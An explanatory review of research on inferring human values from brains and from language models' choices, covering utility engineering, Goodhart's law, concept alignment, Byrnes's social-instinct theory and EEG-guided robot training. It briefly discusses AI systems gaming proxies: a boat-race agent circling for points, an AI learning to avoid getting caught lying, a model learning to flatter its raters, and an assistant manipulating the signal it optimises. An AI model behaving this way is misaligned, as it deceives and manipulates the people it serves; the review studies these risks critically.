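The evidence for dopamine neurons is weaker. Xu and colleagues looked for neurons that became more active when the model unexpectedly succeeded and less active when it unexpectedly failed, and selected 50 in each layer. They show one that peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. But a layer has thousands of neurons, and some would fit a few examples by chance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they rely mainly on case studies. A stricter test would use held-out problems to check whether the neurons' activity rises and falls in proportion to the prediction error.

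Even if both claims are correct, they don't concern value judgments. A model could accurately estimate whether it will solve an equation without representing lying as good or bad.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models prefer by asking them to choose. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², to fit the choices:

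P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, choices formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. Linear probes also predicted the utilities from the activations, and were more accurate in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

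This is good evidence that the choices are orderly. But the choices of a model that always picked the shorter description would also have no cycles and would fit the formula perfectly. Researchers can use the probes to read the ranking from the activations, but that doesn't establish that the model uses the ranking to choose.

The most striking result is that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this by fitting a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

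U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If a = 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b gives an exchange rate of ten to one, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3, so a moderate gap in utility can produce a shocking ratio. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Mazeika and colleagues treat the pattern of choices as more revealing than the denial, but both are answers to questions, and it isn't obvious which better predicts what the model would do.

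Several later studies suggest that results depend heavily on how researchers ask their questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the cultural values that surveys find in models belong to the models or result from the survey's design, and reported significant limitations in the survey method. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares two ways of asking a model about one person's preferences. If the model says a tent is worth $300 to a camper and a stove is worth $80, it should prefer buying her the tent for $250, a gain of $50, to buying her the stove for $50, a gain of $30. According to the paper's title, the models' judgments are not consistent in this way.

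Models that evaluate other models' answers have the same problem. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. Paraphrasing moved the ratings by an average of 3.6 points, and the sign of the rating differed between models 48% of the time. Asking for rankings instead of ratings reduced these figures to 2.3 points and 29%. Jin and colleagues also used human judges, which matters because many steering studies depend on such ratings.

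Some changes of wording have only a small effect. *EconEvals* (2025) measured how patient six models were with money, using 36 versions of a prompt with different people's names, and found relatively little variation. But changing a name is a small edit that shouldn't affect the answer to a question about interest rates.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) helps explain how both sides could be right. It repeated the utility measurements with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But it found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. The preferences seem stable when researchers keep asking the same kind of question, but they may not carry over to other situations.

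### From models to people

Some of these studies compare how values are arranged inside a model with how they are arranged in people. Jin and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat's vectors for security and self-direction pointed in fairly similar directions, although Schwartz's model of human values treats the two as opposed. They concluded that language models don't replicate the human value system. Han and colleagues, however, found an arrangement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that resembled Schwartz's circle.

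The studies used different models, but their different methods could also explain the disagreement. Jin and colleagues compared the vectors directly, while Han and colleagues used principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average of all the vectors first. The vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), for example, point in nearly the same direction, but subtracting their average, (5, 0), turns them into exact opposites, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The subtracted part, which all the values share, might represent something like approving of an idea, and researchers have to decide whether to include it when they compare values.

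Finding Schwartz's circle in a model also wouldn't show that the model and the human brain use the same mechanism. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could learn which values people mention together without having anything like guilt or a fear of losing friends. They also don't always reproduce people's stated values accurately. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of most scales and differed markedly from the values measured in those countries.

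Similar flaws don't prove a shared mechanism. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people who rate requests for harmfulness also give different ratings when the same request is reworded, and interprets this as a sign that they construct their judgments on the spot. A model's answers might shift for that reason, or because one wording was more common in its training data.

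Suppose steering a model towards "guilt" makes it advise the woman to own up about the vase. This could suggest that guilt matters to her decision too. To test that, researchers would have to change how guilty she feels, without changing what she believes about her friend, and see whether she still owns up.

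## What kinds of correlation would engineers need, and which have they used?

Suppose an engineer is building an assistant to act on the woman's values, and wants to read them from her brain. A scientist can use a weak correlation to decide where to look next, but the engineer needs a signal that is accurate for this woman, holds in situations nobody has tested, and has the right causal connection to what she values. The signal also has to keep working when a machine optimizes for it, and to mean something in a machine built differently from a brain. No known signal meets all five requirements, though some research programmes have made progress on one or two.

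### Accuracy, new situations and causes

Suppose the assistant guesses that the woman prefers whichever of two foods produces the stronger signal. If the signal and her preferences have a correlation of ρ and both follow a normal distribution, the guess will be right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.7 gives 75% and 0.9 gives 86%. To be right 95% of the time, the assistant would need a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation also has to hold among her own choices, since a signal that distinguishes selfish people from generous ones may not reveal which snack she wants. And because the assistant could simply ask her, the signal is only worth having if it adds to her answers or corrects them.

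The relation between the signal and her preferences also has to hold outside the original experiment. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, for example, adapt to the range of values on offer. A program might be fitted to a cell while it adds 5 spikes a second for each unit of value. If the cell later adds only 2, an offer worth 4 will add 8 spikes a second, and the program will wrongly calculate its value as 1.6. An engineer who knew about the adaptation could correct for it, but the relation could also change in ways nobody has measured when the choice involves honesty instead of snacks.

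How much the causal connection matters depends on what the assistant can do. If it only watches, a signal that accompanies her values may be enough. If it can change her surroundings, it might change the signal without giving her anything she values. For example, a blush might be a reliable sign that she regrets a lie, but an assistant that tried to stop her blushing could turn down the heating. Even a signal that influences her choices may not be enough. Dopamine drugs seem to make some patients gamble, and an assistant that could act on her brain might make her want whatever was easiest to provide. The engineer needs a signal that the assistant can raise only by giving her more of what she values.

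### When a machine optimises the signal

Optimising a proxy means searching for the option that scores highest on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Suppose the assistant can't observe an option's true value, V, and relies on a proxy, M, that includes some error, E:

M = V + E

Suppose also that V and E are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero. If M and V have a correlation of ρ, then an option with a proxy of m has an expected true value of

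ρ² × m

This is because ρ² is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true value. With a correlation of 0.7, about 49% of any apparent gain is real, so an option that looks 10 points better than the mean is, on average, 4.9 points better. With a correlation of 0.9, the real share is about 81%.

This is disappointing, but the woman still benefits when the assistant searches through more options. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.7, picking the option that looks best out of 100 gives an average true value of about 1.8. Picking from a million gives about 3.4.

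Heavy-tailed errors can be far worse. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same spread. As a simple example of rare, large errors, suppose a proxy is exactly right for 9,999 options in 10,000, and its error on the remaining one is equally likely to be anything from −173 to 173. This proxy also has a correlation of about 0.7 with true value.

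| Options searched | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.25 |

Among 100 options, there is a 1% chance that any has an error, so the second proxy does better. Among a million, about 100 have errors, and the highest-scoring option will almost always be one whose error is close to 173. Its true value is only slightly above average, because the errors are unrelated to true value. An engineer who tested both proxies on 100 options would therefore choose the second, which fails when there are a million.

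The result could be much worse than average if whatever causes the error also does harm, as a drug that stimulated the woman's reward system might. Both proxies have the same correlation, so the engineer can't detect this risk from the correlation alone. The engineer has to know how large the rarest errors are, and those are the hardest to observe.

### Modelling values or what generates them

Worley wants to study the brain's decision process partly because of Goodhart's law. In the discussion of *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, he argues that inferring values from behaviour leaves too large a gap between the measure and the target. People can trust their friends based on behaviour, but he thinks this works only because friends can't optimise very hard. He hopes to narrow the gap by modelling the processes that generate values instead of the values themselves.

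The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he judges his friends on much more than their behaviour, because he also understands in general how people work. He would want similar background knowledge about an AI system, such as what its training encouraged. He also doubted that generators are easier to model than their products, since he finds humans much easier to model than the evolution that produced them.

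Worley agreed that modelling generators is harder. He expects the easier methods to fail, so he wants some researchers to prepare for that. To support his view that power magnifies small mistakes, he cited rulers' policies that he considers well intentioned but harmful, including Stalin's collectivisation of farms. Shah complained that Worley had asserted without argument that Goodhart problems are severe. Shah thought a well-intentioned superintelligent system could make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones.

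Worley is right that a measure can work well for friends and fail under stronger optimisation. But whether it fails depends on its errors, and a model of the generator has errors too. Suppose such a model has five stages between neurons and choices, and each adds enough independent error to multiply the correlation with the truth by 0.95. The final correlation is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so with normally distributed errors only about 60% of an apparent gain is real. A model of the generator might still do better in situations where nobody has seen the woman choose, because it would predict her choices from their causes. It would help against strong optimisation only if its largest errors were also smaller.

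### Transferring values to a different kind of system

A machine can't use even a perfect signal for how much the woman values something if it can't tell what she is valuing. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues illustrate a version of this problem in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

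Suppose the observer starts with no idea which place she prefers, but knows that half of all people think the building is locked. If she prefers fast food, she will go to the restaurant whatever she thinks about the building. If she prefers the bakery, she will go to the restaurant only if she thinks the building is locked. After seeing her go there, the observer should put the probability that she prefers the bakery at

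(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.33

An observer who ignored her beliefs would put it at zero.

Rane and colleagues simulated this situation in three mazes. Someone who didn't notice the shortcuts could reach her preferred goal in only one maze, so she went to the other goal in the remaining two. A standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while a method that also inferred what she had noticed identified the correct one. When 100 people watched the same kind of routes, their conclusions were much closer to the second method's.

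An engineer who uses brain signals can make a similar mistake. Suppose the woman's guilt depends on whether she has betrayed a friend, but the machine has a category only for false statements. If the engineer links her guilt to that category, the machine will treat a lie that protects a surprise party as a betrayal.

### A starting point for learning values

Sarma and his colleagues, who called for replications of research on the neuropsychology of values, also suggested what an AI should know about human values before it starts observing people. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) informally divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The AI would start with the mammalian part. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) takes a list of mammalian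 emotional systems from earlier research: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. It also suggests a different division, which separates human elaborations of these systems, such as storytelling and giving gifts, from the products of deliberation and culture.

Sarma and Hay describe a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. A robot that already knew about attachment might need fewer examples to learn not to do this. But people love some animals and eat others, and on a farm the same animal may be both a companion and food, so the robot would still have to learn the details from the family.

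This approach needs less accuracy than reading a person's values from a signal, because the starting point can be wrong about an individual as long as the AI remains uncertain enough to correct it. Emotions that people share with other mammals may also be more stable across cultures than opinions. But a list of emotions doesn't limit errors under optimisation, and it gives the AI little help applying them to particular cases. An assistant could infer from the list that the woman probably cares about her friend, but not whether caring requires her to own up about the vase or to spare her friend's feelings.

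Neither paper reports an AI that learned faster or more safely because it started with mammalian values. By 2018 Sarma and colleagues had set up an online project to collect studies worth replicating. They also proposed experiments on simulated animals, beginning with species as simple as a worm with 302 neurons. One aim was to find out whether some species are more prone to addictive behaviour than others, because addiction resembles an AI exploiting its reward.

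### Reverse-engineering social instincts

Byrnes wants to know how the brain acquires social motives, so that engineers could give an AI similar ones. An essay in Asterisk magazine describes his theory, which divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

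Innate circuits can't contain the concept of a friend, because each person learns that concept from experience. Byrnes proposes that such circuits could still make people care about friends through "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose a child's innate circuits produce distress when she sees someone cry. An assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to use those that help it predict the distress, such as neurons that represent "I hurt my friend" but not ones that represent "I'm in the kitchen". Years later, the thought of letting a friend blame the cat could activate the assessor even though nobody is crying.

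If this is right, it partly solves the problem of meaning. An AI wouldn't need to share the woman's concept of a friend, because a signal could become associated with whatever concepts the AI had developed. But the signal could also become associated with the wrong concept. If people cried only when they discovered the AI's lies, it might learn to avoid getting caught.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, offers some anatomical support for the two subsystems. In mice, deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types. Chen and Macosko argue that innate drives need many specialised cells, whereas learning needs many copies of a general-purpose circuit. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and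 thank him for help with the writing, so their proposal is not independent of his.

The variety of cells is also only weak evidence about social instincts. Chen and Macosko note that swallowing alone involves dozens of muscles and constant adjustment to breathing, so reflexes may account for much of the variety. Experiments on particular circuits are more informative. According to Asterisk, a laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after it. But nobody has fully worked out how Thought Assessors would operate or which circuits produce each human social instinct. Testing the theory could take large brain-mapping projects, according to the essay.

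Byrnes's approach would give an AI motives of its own, but an AI that disliked hurting people could still misjudge what the woman wants. It might also inherit human weaknesses. Chen and Macosko point out that refined sugar and addictive drugs exploit innate human drives, and compare this to an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but scored more points by circling to collect power-ups. A more capable system with copies of human drives might find many more such shortcuts.

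The approach also depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects that large language models won't reach general intelligence and that researchers will turn to systems organised more like the brain. The Asterisk essay agrees with much of the theory but accepts that it has little to offer AI safety if language models turn out sufficient.

### The brain as a working example

In *Neuroscience and Alignment*, Garrett Baker makes a more general case for studying the brain. He argues that the brain is a working example of a system with human values, so researchers could study values there without first solving many philosophical problems. He hopes the brain contains mechanisms for values, or for generating them, that scientists can understand separately from the rest of the brain. If it doesn't, he thinks other methods would have problems too, because an AI trained on people's ratings would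 lack some computation that human morality requires.

The mistake in this last argument is to equate having a value with respecting it. Someone can buy kosher food for a guest without sharing the guest's faith or knowing how the guest came to hold it. An assistant could likewise learn what the woman cares about without containing whatever made her care.

One reader argued that social pressures and biological limits constantly shape a person's moral judgments, as a hole shapes a puddle, so the same algorithms might reach different conclusions in a brain hundreds of times larger. Baker thought most people would be unlikely to lose a drive as basic as not wanting to kill their friends and family, and added that finding out what keeps values in place is a technical problem. The objection is about whether values stay stable in new situations, and neither had evidence from an enlarged brain. Another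 reader pointed out that before researchers could extract values, they would have to make structural assumptions about which parts of the brain count as values.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes a wider programme that includes inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, anatomy and recordings, but not copying them exactly. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of its co-authors describes another use of neuroscience. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave with high confidence. A machine that searches hard for high scores can exploit such errors, so if engineers understood why people don't make them, they might be able to build proxies with fewer large errors. The co-author concedes that scientists poorly understand both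 how people avoid these errors and how they balance competing rewards.

There is some evidence that brain recordings can help with this problem in vision. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which a vision model became harder to fool after researchers trained it to resemble macaque brain recordings. Karpov, Cho and colleagues, who wrote the paper, tried something similar with moral judgment.

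### Training machines on brain signals

Karpov and colleagues trained language models on brain scans of people reading about moral, immoral and neutral acts, on a set of moral questions, or on both. They then calculated a "brain score", the correlation between the brain activity they predicted from the model and the actual activity in held-out scans. The largest model scored 0.271 before this training and 0.273 after training on both together. When they trained it on the scans first and then the questions, it scored 0.237.

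Adding the scans did not reliably improve the models' answers to moral questions either. The models also matched activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than they matched activity in visual regions, which the researchers included as a control. All the models had fewer than 900 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and Karpov and colleagues thought larger sets of brain data were needed. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the approach, but it provides no evidence that the approach works for moral judgment.

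Experiments with simulated robots have had more success. Several use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this response to train a simulated arm to move a can around other objects. A program estimated the probability, p, that a person had seen an error, and the arm got a reward of 1 − p in addition to rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none for an arm without the brain signal and 54% for one with a detailed reward designed by hand. For each of the 12 people, the researchers had trained the program on the other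 11, and it was usually 70% to 90% accurate. The program could therefore detect the signal in new people, which is part of what an engineer would need.

But the recordings came from an earlier experiment in which those 12 people watched a real robot, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. The arm could learn about its own mistakes from the recordings only if some rule matched recorded error responses to those mistakes, and any such rule would reflect what the researchers counted as a mistake. The experiment shows that an arm can learn from a noisy signal of this type, but not that it learned what any of the 12 people wanted.

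Giving the signal more weight can make things worse. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), Kim, Shin and Jang trained an arm using

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the brain signal, 37% with the signal's weight (α) at 0.3, and 14% with α at 0.5. The standard deviations were around 40 percentage points, so the differences are uncertain. The researchers suggest that the larger weight amplified noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious.

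The formula could also encourage caution. Suppose the arm hovers in a safe position where p is 0.1. With α at 0.5, it earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at every step without moving the object. If these rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing, the arm does best by hovering. In the earlier experiment, the largest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results, so a weight that is safe for one task may not be safe for another.

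Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used existing recordings from fNIRS, which tracks blood oxygen near the surface of the brain with infrared light. The recordings came from 21 people who had watched or controlled a robot as it moved a block. The researchers trained a program to detect from the recordings whether the robot's actions were good, then used the program's output to train a simulated robot in three ways. Adjusting the robot's estimates of how good each action was helped most. Choosing which past experiences it learned from helped slightly, and adjusting its reward made almost no difference. The benefits shrank when the researchers added random mistakes to the program's output, which suggests that the benefits came from the information in that output. The output helped only early in training.

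Santaniello and colleagues labelled an action as good if it was close to what a near-optimal controller would do. They acknowledge that the participants might have judged it differently. This matters little for moving a block, because people mostly agree on what counts as success. No such controller exists to provide labels in the case of the woman and the vase. Even a perfect error detector wouldn't reveal her values. If she watched a burglar fumble with a lock, her brain might register his mistake even though she was glad he made it.

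Recording people's brains whenever a machine learns is also expensive. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a driving system that avoids this by predicting EEG error responses from images of the scene and using the prediction as part of its reward. But the prediction is a proxy for the brain response, which is itself a proxy for what people would judge on reflection. If the correlation is 0.7 at each step and the errors are independent and normal, the prediction's correlation with people's judgments is 0.49, so only about 24% of an apparent gain is real.

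*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording activity in the brain's valuation regions while people evaluate an AI model's output, then using the recordings to train the model. It also suggests combining the recordings with people's ratings, which could help even if the brain signal is no more accurate than the ratings. Suppose each correlates at 0.7 with what the woman really values. If their errors are independent and equally large, their average has a correlation of about 0.81, and the share of an apparent gain that is real rises from 49% to about 66%. But if flattery raises both her rating and her brain activity, averaging won't remove that error, and the model will still learn to flatter her.
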